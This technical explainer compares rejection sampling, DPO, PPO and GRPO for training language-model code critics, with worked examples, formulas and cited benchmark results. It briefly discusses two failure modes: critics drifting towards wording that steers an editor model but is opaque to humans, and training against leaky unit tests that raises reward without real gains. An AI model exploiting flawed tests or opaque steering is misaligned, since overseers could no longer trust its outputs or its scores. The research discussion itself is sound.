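# Training language models to critique code: PPO and DPO compared with rejection sampling

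## Code critics and how their feedback is measured

A code critic is a language model that reads a program and the problem it should solve, then describes what is wrong with the program. An editor, either a second language model or a person, uses this critique to rewrite the program. Human programmers have long worked this way in code review, and automated coding systems often include a reviewer too. Cao and He (2026) note in *ExecuCritic* that these reviewers are usually prompted to review code without being trained for it.

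Researchers can train a critic by sampling several critiques and training on the best one (rejection sampling), by training on pairs of better and worse critiques (direct preference optimisation, DPO), or by letting the critic write new critiques and reinforcing the ones that help (proximal policy optimisation, PPO). To compare these methods, they need to measure how good a critique is, and most look at what happens to the program after the critique.

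### The critic and the editor

Chae, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *COFFEE-GYM*, give a small example. The task is to write a function that checks whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. Somebody has submitted a program along these lines:

```python
def has_zero_triple(nums):
    for i in range(1, len(nums)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(nums)):
            for k in range(j + 1, len(nums)):
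                if nums[i] + nums[j] + nums[k] == 0:
                    return True
    return False
```

Python list positions start at 0, so a loop that begins at 1 skips the first number. The function therefore returns False for the list 5, −2, −3, although the numbers sum to zero.

A wrong critique of this program is the advice to check the if-statement and make sure that the three elements do not share a position. Programs of this kind often have that bug, but this one doesn't, because each inner loop starts one place after the loop around it. The editor follows the advice and adds a condition that i, j and k must all differ, but the function still fails. The right critique is that the outer loop should start at index 0 instead of 1. The editor changes that one line, and the function works.

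The critic takes a problem description q and a faulty program y and writes a critique c. The editor takes q, y and c and writes a revised program y′. One critique and the revision that follows it make up an editing round. The names "critic" and "editor" follow *COFFEE* (Moon, Chae and colleagues, 2023), an earlier project by largely the same group. Other papers call the critic a feedback model and the editor a generator or coder.

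Separating the critic, which finds bugs, from the editor, which fixes them, is useful when the editor cannot be retrained. This is often the case, because companies offer many strong models only through a paid interface. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat the editor as a black box that takes in text and returns a program, and they train only the critic. There are also reasons to freeze the editor when its weights are available. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, argue that retraining a general-purpose model for one task can disrupt its other abilities, and that a small critic costs far less to train. Their critic had 770 million parameters, and its editor, GPT-3, was more than 200 times larger.

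A person can also read, check and overrule a separate critique because it is written in plain language. However, a critic that learns only from results could drift towards wording that steers the editor but means little to a human reader. Akyürek and colleagues saw minimal drift of this kind in their critiques, though they had added no explicit safeguard against it.

### Unit tests, pass@1, corrections and regressions

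A unit test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should give. For the function above, one test might pair the list 5, −2, −3 with the answer True. Researchers usually count a program as correct if it passes every test for its problem, so the verdict is only as reliable as the tests. The faulty function would pass if every test could be answered correctly without the first number in its list.

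The standard score is pass@1, the share of problems solved when the model submits one program for each. To estimate it with less noise, researchers sometimes sample n programs per problem, count the c correct ones, and average c/n over all problems.

For a critic, pass@1 alone hides too much. Some of the programs it reads are already right, and a bad critique can lead the editor to break them. Xie and colleagues therefore report two further numbers. The correction rate is the share of all programs that were wrong at first and right after revision. The regression rate is the share of all programs that were right at first and wrong after revision. The three numbers fit together:

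pass@1 after revision = pass@1 before + correction rate − regression rate

Their results on CodeContests, a set of hard competitive programming problems, show why it matters to separate corrections from regressions. The editor, the open model Qwen2.5-Coder, solved 7.88% of the problems unaided. When the same model, without further training, also wrote the critiques, it corrected 2.30% and regressed 1.82%, for a final pass@1 of 8.36%. A critic trained on example critiques led to the same pass@1, but with 3.52% corrections and 3.03% regressions. Following the trained critic's advice, the editor broke nearly two in five of the programs that had worked.

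(The wording in the paper suggests fractions of the initially wrong or initially right programs. The numbers only add up as shares of all programs: 7.88 + 3.52 − 3.03 comes to 8.37, which matches the reported 8.36 up to rounding.)

Several code-editing benchmarks contain only incorrect programs, including HumanEvalFix, which has 164 Python functions with manually inserted bugs, and the set of 180 problems on which Chae and colleagues test their critics. Regressions cannot occur on such a benchmark, so pass@1 equals the correction rate. The benchmark also does not penalize a critic that finds fault with every program, whereas one that mixed correct and incorrect programs would.

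### Why copying good critiques is not enough

The obvious way to train a critic is to show it good critiques. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs word by word. Take a reference critique made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) $c_1, \ldots, c_T$. Training adjusts the critic's parameters θ to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(c_t \mid q, y, c_1, \ldots, c_{t-1})$$

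It raises the probability that the critic gives to each next token of the reference, given the problem, the faulty program and the critique so far. The formula does not include an editor or unit tests.

Nearly all the value of the correct critique of the three-numbers function is in two digits, the 1 where the loop starts and the 0 where it should start. If a critic splits its probability evenly between "0" and "1" for the second digit, the loss on that token is log 2, about 0.69. The loss is the same if it splits its probability evenly between "start" and "begin", even though the wrong digit ruins the repair and either verb would do. The loss can also be high for a good critique that makes the same point as the reference in different words. SFT therefore rewards likely wording, and a likely critique need not be useful. In *SCOPE*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still begin with SFT,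 but mainly to teach their critic its role and output format. They warn that a critic trained only this way may write fluent, reasonable-looking analysis that fails to get the program fixed.

Moon and colleagues collected 44,782 examples of wrong programs and their corrected versions from a competitive programming site, and had ChatGPT describe how each correct version differed from the wrong one. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a critic, a copy of the open 7-billion-parameter model Code Llama, to write those descriptions from the problem and the wrong program alone. They trained a second copy as the editor. On held-out problems, ChatGPT's critiques helped the editor considerably, but the SFT critic's did not. The team wrote on the *Coffee* project page that editing with the SFT critic's critiques went worse than editing with none. On HumanEvalFix, the editor scored 42.6%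 without critiques and 38.4% with the SFT critic. Further training the critic with DPO raised the editor's score to 45.9%.

Human raters who looked at the SFT critiques found that the critic could propose sound fixes for the errors it named but struggled to find the error that mattered. A plausible reason is that ChatGPT could see the corrected program when it wrote each description in the training data. The critic had to learn to write with the same confidence without seeing the corrected program, and a confident tone is much easier to learn than debugging.

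The drop on HumanEvalFix is seven functions out of 164, which on its own is weak evidence that the harm is general. Later experiments by Chae and colleagues gave mixed results. They used critiques from OpenCodeInterpreter, an open model fine-tuned on machine-written code feedback. With these critiques, the editor DeepSeek-Coder rose from 60.4% to 64.6% on HumanEvalFix but fell from 33.8% to 30.5% on the 180 problems. Another editor, CodeGemma, fell from 53.7% to 36.5% on HumanEvalFix. An SFT critic can help, but whether it does seems to depend on the editor and the problems, and the harm can be large.

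### The forerunners of 2023

Two other 2023 projects took different approaches to the same problem. In one, described in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), paid annotators wrote critiques explaining the faults in programs that had failed their unit tests. One program should have summed the three lowest positive numbers in a list but took the three lowest numbers instead. The annotator explained that it had to disregard negatives and zero. A refiner (an editor, in the terms used here) then rewrote each program based on its critique. The team kept the rewrites that passed the tests and fine-tuned the original code-writing model on them.

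The refiner first needed its own training, because a critique is of little use to a model that cannot act on it. It started as CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, it repaired only 2.0% of the programs in one attempt when given the right critique, and 0.4% when given a critique meant for another program. Fine-tuning on 44 tasks raised the repair rate with the right critique to 19%.

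The code-writing model's pass@1 on 100 beginner problems rose from 26% to 36% after training on 78 repaired programs. When an earlier OpenAI model, InstructGPT, replaced the annotators, pass@1 was 19% or 25%, depending on the prompt. Worse critiques probably explain part of that gap, since InstructGPT often declared broken code correct or restated the task. But InstructGPT also wrote the repairs in that condition, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the critiques.

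Chen and colleagues trained the refiner and the code writer but no critic, and the new code writer needs no critiques when it is used. Their approach was also expensive. Annotators received $23 and spent 27 minutes per example on average, though this included writing a repair by hand. At that price, the 44,782 examples in the dataset of Moon and colleagues would have cost about a million dollars.

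Akyürek and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a critic for planning everyday actions, summarising passages and sorting words alphabetically, but not for code. They first trained the critic with SFT on example critiques. The critic then critiqued answers from GPT-3, and GPT-3, whose weights stayed fixed, revised its answers in response. The reward for PPO was the similarity between the revised answer and a reference answer.

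The sorting task is the most informative, because a list is either in order or not. GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly at first, but only 38.9% after revision with the SFT critic. That critic had learned from artificially scrambled lists, whose mistakes did not resemble GPT-3's. PPO raised the score to 66.1%, but GPT-3 also reached 65.9% when every critique was simply "Improve the answer." So on this task reinforcement learning mostly undid the damage from SFT. Ideal critiques raised the score to 75.9%, so there was still room for improvement.

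### The standard error of a pass rate

Most of these benchmarks have a few hundred problems at most, and chance alone can move a score by several points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible problems. If a model solves a share p of n problems, with one submission for each, the standard error of that share is

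$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is roughly how far the measured share of solved problems typically lies from the share the model would solve in the whole pool. With the PPO-trained critic of Chae and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder solved 47.2% of the 180 test problems. The standard error is √(0.472 × 0.528 / 180) = 0.037, or about 3.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 40% to 55%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many problems.

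The difference between two critics' scores is noisier than either score alone. If two critics each score near 47% on separate sets of 180 problems, the standard error of the gap is √(3.7² + 3.7²), or about 5.3 points, and the gap has to exceed 10 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which gives both models the same problems and computes the standard error from the difference in their scores on each one. Problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and taking the difference cancels this shared variation. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap falls to 3.7 points and the threshold to about 7. A paired comparison requires both models' results on each problem, so it cannot be done from two published percentages.

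Moon and colleagues report a fall from 42.6% to 38.4% on HumanEvalFix. Its standard error under the unpaired formula is 5.4 points, which is larger than the fall itself, so chance could easily have produced it. The fall from 63.7% to 38.9% in the sorting task, on 1,000 test lists, has a standard error of 2.2 points and is too large to be realistically due to chance.

The formula slightly understates uncertainty on small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with 100 questions and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is more accurate in small samples. For a score of 47.2% on 180 problems, the Wilson interval is almost identical to the simple one. The correction matters much more for scores near 0% or 100%, where the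 simple formula can give an error of zero.

Neither interval accounts for variation between training runs. A second critic, trained on the same data with a different random seed, could score a few points higher or lower, and measuring that variation would require repeated runs.

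## How rejection sampling, DPO and PPO learn from scored critiques

Rejection sampling, DPO and PPO need only a score for each critique, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs a reference critique to copy. The score can come from running unit tests on the program after the editor revises it. Chae and colleagues use the share of tests that the revised program passes, while Xie and colleagues use 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. Either score can be the outcome reward R(c) of a critique c.

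Suppose a critic writes ten critiques of the three-numbers function, and the ten revised programs pass these shares of the tests:

1.0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0, 0

The first critique tells the editor to start the outer loop at index 0. The others miss the bug to varying degrees, and the average score is 0.34. All the methods below make the first critique more likely, but they differ in how they use the other nine and in whether the critic writes new critiques as it improves.

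### The shared goal

To limit drift into strange wording that happens to score well, the usual goal subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_\theta}[R(c)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(c)$ is the probability that the critic in training gives to critique c, for a given problem and program, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)$ is the probability under the starting model, usually an SFT critic. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(c)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(c))$ over critiques that the critic in training writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. β sets the penalty per nat.

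This goal has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(c) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(c)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_{c} \pi_{\text{ref}}(c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(c)}{\beta}\right)$$

Substituting it into the goal gives $J(\theta) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on θ. The second is never positive and is zero only if the critic matches $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes $J$.

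Suppose the ten critiques are the only possible ones and the starting critic writes each with probability 10%. With β = 0.5, the best possible critic writes the first critique 30% of the time, each critique scoring 0.6 14% of the time, each scoring 0.3 7% of the time, and each failure 4% of the time. Its average reward is 0.56, and its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.23 nats. With β = 0.1, the penalty is weaker, and the best possible critic writes the first critique 96% of the time. A critique that the starting model never writes keeps a probability of zero for every β.

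Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real critic, because $Z$ sums over every possible critique and each one would need its own revision and test run. Rejection sampling, DPO and PPO approximate $\pi^*$ in different ways from a sample of critiques.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling has three steps. The starting critic writes n critiques for each faulty program, the tests score them, and the critic then trains on the best-scored one with the SFT loss:

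$$L_{\text{RS}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(q,y)} \log \pi_\theta(c_{\text{best}} \mid q, y)$$

In the example, rejection sampling adds the first critique to the training set and discards the other nine. The loss treats a critique that scored 0.6, which came partway to a repair, the same as one that scored zero. No term in the loss directly lowers the probability of a failed critique. That probability falls only because the probabilities of all critiques must add up to one.

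How far can one round take the critic? If training works perfectly, the new critic writes the way the old one would if somebody always picked the best of its n attempts. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this selection moves the model by at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

nats. Earlier papers had treated the formula as an equality. For n = 10 it gives 2.30 − 0.9, or about 1.4 nats. The formula is nearly exact when critiques rarely repeat and all have different scores, but it can be far too high when there are only a few distinct outcomes. If the model flips a fair coin and heads is better, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however many flips the selection gets.

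Pass/fail rewards are more like the coin example. Suppose that, on a harder bug, 5% of the starting critic's critiques lead to a full repair and the rest score zero. Ten samples contain at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Best-of-10 selection therefore raises the success rate from 5% to 40% while moving only 0.56 nats from the starting critic. This is the exact optimum of the shared goal for β = 0.39. With β = 0.1, the optimum would be a critic that succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 3 nats from the start, and the target of one round of best-of-ten imitation is far short of that.

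Many implementations go further and keep only the successes. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests one of these on mathematics. The 1.4-nat limit does not apply to this version, because every training example is a success. But 60% of bugs this hard then contribute no examples, and a team would need 59 samples per bug for a 95% chance of finding at least one success. Scoring repairs by the share of tests they pass helps here, because the best of ten failed repairs may still be better than the rest.

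### DPO

DPO rearranges the exact solution so that the reward is on the left:

$$R(c) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)} + \beta \log Z$$

Read this way, any critic implies a reward for each critique, namely β times the log of how much more likely the critique has become since the start of training. Rafailov and colleagues combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers critique $c^+$ to $c^-$ as $\sigma(R(c^+) - R(c^-))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Only the difference in rewards matters, so the intractable Z cancels. What remains is a loss that needs pairs of critiques and two language models:

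$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(c^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(c^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c^-)}\right)$$

The original DPO recipe samples critiques from the starting model once, labels the pairs, and trains on that fixed set. In the example, a pair might be the first critique and one that scored zero. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the first critique and lowers that of the zero-scoring one, weighting both terms by β times a number between 0 and 1. That number starts at one half and shrinks as the critic learns to favor the first critique over the other. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

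Unlike rejection sampling, DPO explicitly trains the model against failed critiques, but it discards some of the information in the scores. A pair scored 1.0 and 0 produces the same loss as a pair scored 1.0 and 0.6, although the losing critique in the second pair was much better. The ten scores allow 35 pairs with a clear winner, and using all of them would recover the ranking but not the sizes of the gaps.

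Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, avoid this loss of information. They start from the same exact solution but estimate Z from the sampled critiques, then train with a squared error:

$$L_{\text{RCO}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(c_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_i)} + \log Z - \frac{R(c_i)}{\beta}\right)^2$$

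Every critique now has its own target. With β = 0.5, the first critique in the example should become 3.0 times as likely as before, each critique scored 0.6 should become 1.4 times as likely, each scored 0.3 0.75 times, and each failure 0.41 times. These proportions match those of the optimal critic above. The method's reward is the share of revisions that a judge model prefers to the original answer, so the method also works on tasks without tests.

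Two further weaknesses follow from the DPO formula. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the good critique becomes less likely. For example, the gap is the same whether the good critique falls to half its original probability and the failed one to a twelfth, or the good one triples and the failed one halves. In the first case, the lost probability goes to critiques outside the pair, which nobody has scored.

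The other weakness is that Bradley–Terry treats preferences as noisy, while labels derived from fixed scores are not. Under Bradley–Terry, a critique with reward 0 should still beat one with reward 1 in 27% of comparisons, but with fixed scores the higher-scoring critique always wins. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the critic favors the better critique more strongly, and it never reaches a minimum. The length and learning rate of the training run therefore determine how far the critic moves, and β no longer controls the balance between reward and penalty as it does in the shared goal.

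### PPO

PPO abandons the fixed set of critiques. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it for simulated robots and video games, where an agent acts, collects rewards and adjusts. For a critic, each token is an action, and the reward arrives after the last one. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. The current critic writes fresh critiques for a batch of faulty programs.
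2. The editor revises the programs, and the tests score the revisions.
3. A value network predicts the reward from each point in each critique, and the gap between outcome and prediction gives every token an advantage.
4. The critic takes several gradient steps that make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.

The simplest advantage is $A_t = R - V_t$, where $V_t$ is the value network's prediction just before token t. A well-trained value network would predict 0.34 before the first word of any critique in the example. The advantage at that point is +0.66 for the first critique, +0.26 for the critiques that scored 0.6, −0.04 for those that scored 0.3 and −0.34 for the failures.

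In principle, the value network can also identify which tokens affected the outcome, whereas the SFT loss can't distinguish a decisive digit from an interchangeable verb. Suppose a critique has reached "should start at index", and the next digit is equally likely to be 0, which leads to a full repair, or 1, which leads to no repair. The value network predicts 0.5 at this point, and its prediction rises to 1.0 if the critic writes 0. An advantage computed from that change is +0.5 for this token and close to zero for the polite closing sentence that follows.

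Several gradient steps on one batch create a danger, because the critic may move so far that the old critiques no longer represent what it writes. PPO tracks the change with a probability ratio for each token,

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(c_t \mid q, y, c_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(c_t \mid q, y, c_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the critic that wrote the batch. It then maximises the average over tokens of

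$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

With ε = 0.2 and an old probability of 50% for each digit, the objective stops rewarding increases in the right digit's probability beyond 60% and decreases in the wrong digit's probability below 40%. It rewards further changes only after the critic writes new critiques. If other updates have moved a token's probability in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient moves the probability back.

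Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best result as 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping. The second average was negative because training on one task ended far below random. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that clipping limits the incentive to move but does not cap the ratio or the KL divergence itself. Language-model training therefore usually keeps the KL penalty as well, subtracting $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward at each token.

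The value network needs its own training, on the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that follow. What if it is wrong? With the simple advantage $R - V_t$, an error does not bias the average update. A baseline b that is the same for every possible next token contributes

$$b \sum_{c_t} \pi_\theta(c_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c_t) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{c_t} \pi_\theta(c_t) = 0$$

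because the probabilities always sum to one. But errors do make individual updates noisier. If the network predicted 0.7 for the example, PPO would push both 0.6 critiques down, although they are well above average, and only a large number of samples would correct this. Advantages computed from changes in the prediction are worse off, since there the errors can bias the update too.

The value network's prediction is harder than usual when training a critic, because it has to account for what the critic will write next and what the editor will then do. Xie and colleagues argue that gradient variance grows with both the space of critiques and the space of revisions. If the editor succeeds 60% of the time when it follows a certain critique, a single pass/fail revision estimates the critique's value with a standard deviation of 0.49. Averaging five revisions, as Yu and colleagues do for each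 critique, cuts this to 0.22 but requires five editor runs. Xie and colleagues found the value network's estimates too noisy in practice and switched to GRPO.

### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 project to train an open model for mathematics, introduced GRPO as a cheaper relative of PPO. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) explains, the value network is typically about as large as the model in training, and it has to learn a prediction for every token from a reward that arrives only at the last one. GRPO drops it. The critic writes a group of G critiques for the same program, and each critique's advantage is its distance from the group average in standard deviations:

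$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

The ten scores have a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.304. The first critique gets an advantage of +2.2, the 0.6 critiques +0.9, the 0.3 critiques −0.1 and the failures −1.1. All tokens of a critique share its advantage, so GRPO cannot single out the decisive digit within one critique. It has to find it by comparing many critiques. The probability ratio and the clipping are the same as in PPO, and the KL penalty goes directly into the loss. (*DeepSeekMath* itself took a single update per batch of 64 outputs per question. The ratio is exactly 1 at that point, so clipping had nothing to do.)

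Subtracting the group average also removes any amount that all ten critiques' scores share. If the original function already passed 30% of the tests, subtracting that 0.3 from every score would not change the advantages.

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference in score into a large advantage. If nine critiques score 0 and one scores 0.1, the standard deviation is only 0.03, so the 0.1 critique gets an advantage of +3.0, more than the full repair received in the main example. With pass/fail rewards and a success rate of p within the group, successes get $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and failures get $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. One success in ten gets +3, and each of the nine failures gets −0.33. On an easy bug with nine successes, the one failure gets −3. If all ten critiques score the same, GRPO learns nothing from them, which happens in 60% of groups of ten on the bug with a 5% success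 rate.

*DeepSeekMath* also puts all of these methods into one formula. Each one averages $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c)$ over some set of outputs, multiplied by a weight. The choice of method comes down to who wrote the outputs and what the weights are. For the ten critiques, at the start of training, they are:

| Method | Who writes the critiques | Score 1.0 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.3 | Score 0 |
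|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | starting critic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO, one pair | starting critic | +β/2 | 0 | 0 | −β/2 for one, 0 for two |
| PPO, accurate value network | current critic | +0.66 | +0.26 | −0.04 | −0.34 |
| GRPO | current critic | +2.2 | +0.9 | −0.1 | −1.1 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the learning rate rescales each entire row. The PPO row gives the advantage at the first token.

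### Fresh critiques and fixed ones

The second column of the table may matter as much as the weights. Suppose DPO trains the critic to stop writing the three critiques that scored zero. The critic might then make a new mistake, such as naming the right loop but telling the editor to start it at index 2. DPO's fixed data contain no pair about this mistake, so further training on them cannot correct it. PPO would score the new critique in the next batch and make it less likely.

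*Ultra-DPO* (2026) gives an example of this from chat models. A model trained with DPO on a public set of human preferences kept getting better at telling preferred from rejected responses in held-out pairs, but its win rate against the starting model rose and then fell. The model had continued to learn about the fixed responses in the dataset after it stopped writing responses like them.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, compare how many preference pairs are needed with and without collecting new ones during training. Their measure of difficulty, C, is large when the starting model rarely writes outputs like the ideal model's. Any method restricted to pairs from the starting model needs, in the worst case, on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to get within an error ε of the ideal model. DPO that collects a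 new batch from the current model in each round needs on the order of $C \log(1/\varepsilon)$. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 100C pairs from the starting model or 2.3C collected in rounds, and reaching 0.01 takes 10,000C or 4.6C. Each round brings the model closer to the ideal one, so the next batch contains more useful comparisons.

The proof assumes a simple class of models, preferences that follow Bradley–Terry exactly, and batches above a minimum size. No real critic meets these conditions, so the numbers are better read as a reason to expect a gap than as a prediction of its size. Kim and colleagues also show that a carefully designed sampler, which mixes fresh outputs with ones chosen in advance, can converge in two rounds. Fixed data are a bigger problem when they come from a model that rarely produces good outputs.

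In the standard pipeline, a team collects preferences, trains a reward model on them, and uses the reward model to score fresh outputs. These scores add no information about what people prefer, because the reward model was trained only on the original data. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that, under ideal conditions, this pipeline reaches the same optimum as training directly on the fixed preference pairs. The conditions include perfect optimisation and a reward model that can express the same set of rewards as the language model itself.

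Training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning usually works better in practice than training directly on preferences. Of the explanations tested in experiments on summarisation, the one that held up is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A reward model can learn the simple rule for a good answer from limited data, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among models that do well under that rule. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) offers some support for the claim about reward models. It reports that separately trained preference models judged newly generated outputs more accurately than the reward implied by a DPO-trained model.

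The case for fresh data looks stronger for code critics than in this puzzle, because a reward that comes from running the tests is not a summary of old preferences. Once the editor has acted on a new critique, the test results add information that was not in the data. Checking a revision is also far easier than writing a useful critique, because finding the faulty index takes insight and running 35 tests does not. The equivalence that Swamy and colleagues prove would apply to a critic trained against a learned reward model, but not directly to one trained against the tests.

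Generating fresh data takes a lot of compute, however. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, point out that DPO needs no value network and avoids generating text during training, the slow part of PPO. Training a critic adds more compute, because every fresh critique also needs at least one revision from the editor and a test run.

### Rejection sampling on fresh critiques

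Neither the rejection sampling loss nor the DPO loss requires a fixed set of critiques. A team can run a round of rejection sampling, use the improved critic to write new critiques, and repeat. If the rounds are short enough, this becomes a policy-gradient method, like PPO.

The simplest member of that family, REINFORCE, multiplies the gradient of each output's log-probability by its reward. With pass/fail rewards, the average step is

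$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c)\big] = p\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c) \mid \text{success}\big]$$

where p is the success rate. The right-hand side is a step of fine-tuning on the successes alone. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) accordingly treats repeated rejection sampling as a special case of REINFORCE with rewards of 1 or 0. And since a baseline does not change the average step, giving failures a negative weight does not change it either. With fresh critiques, pass/fail rewards and one small step at a time, failures mainly reduce the noise. They have a larger role when rewards are graded, when the critic takes several steps on each batch, or when the data are fixed.

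Xiong and colleagues tested how much of the gap remains when every method gets fresh data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, with four new answers per problem in each round, and averaged its accuracy over three benchmarks. The untrained model scored 23.6%. DPO with fresh pairs reached 48.8%, repeated rejection sampling 52.3%, PPO 52.5% and GRPO 56.3%. Adding PPO's probability ratio and clipping to rejection sampling raised its score to 56.1%, close to GRPO's. On a smaller Llama model, the two methods scored 27.6% and 28.4%. Rejection sampling with the ratio but without clipping did worse than the plain version.

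This is good evidence that a method which discards its failures can do nearly as well as one that uses them, at least in mathematics. It also suggests that if PPO beats one round of rejection sampling, part of its lead may come from fresh critiques rather than from the algorithm. A fairer comparison would give rejection sampling the same number of rounds. *DeepSeekMath* similarly reports that rejection sampling from the current model beat sampling from the fixed starting model, and that the gap opened late in training, when the two models had diverged. GRPO did better still, but it used graded scores from a reward model while rejection sampling used right-or-wrong labels, so the loss was not the only difference.

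Failures still had some value in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. Rejection sampling improved faster than GRPO at first, but its answers quickly became less varied, and GRPO eventually overtook it. One likely reason is that rejection sampling keeps reinforcing whichever correct answers it happened to draw, even on problems the model always solves, where GRPO's advantages are all zero. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from text-based reasoning tasks: training needs both successes, which sharpen patterns that already work, and failures, which encourage exploration.

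Not every failure is useful, however. Xiong and colleagues found that problems on which all four answers were wrong hurt plain REINFORCE, which gave wrong answers a reward of −1. GRPO ignores such groups automatically, and this explained most of its advantage over REINFORCE, while dividing by the standard deviation made little difference. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that making a group of failures less likely frees up probability for other answers, but the group doesn't show which answers should get it. For example, a critic that has misread the three-numbers function ten times learns only that those ten readings are wrong.

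The same paper argues for trusting failures more than successes, because a failed test is firm evidence that a program is wrong, while a wrong program can still pass incomplete tests. This reasoning holds for programs but applies poorly to critiques. The editor may fail to repair the code after an excellent critique or fix the bug by itself after a useless one, so a critique's success and failure labels can both be wrong.

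Such errors weaken the case for fresh data. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, compared DPO on fixed pairs with DPO on fresh ones, using the same external reward model for both. The model trained on fixed pairs gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and held the gain, while the one trained on fresh pairs stayed within 0.2 points of its starting score. *CroCo* attributes this to biases in the reward model, which a model keeps finding and amplifying if it keeps optimising against live scores, whereas fixed pairs expose training to those biases only once. A critic trained with PPO also keeps optimising against live scores, which come from the editor and the tests instead of a reward model.

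## Does the repaired program measure the quality of a critique?

Botched and lucky repairs make the score of any single critique unreliable, so training on test results depends on right critiques scoring higher, on average, than wrong ones. Chae and colleagues checked this with critiques they had already labelled right or wrong. With GPT-4-Turbo as the editor, the right critiques scored barely higher on average.

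### Tests, model judges and human raters

Tests on the revised program check what the code does, so a critique can't satisfy them through smooth wording alone, but the tests can be incomplete. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that the original tests of MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, accept 15.3% of the model-written programs that a longer test suite rejects. On inspection, only about half of these programs are wrong. In the same survey, training against leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged.

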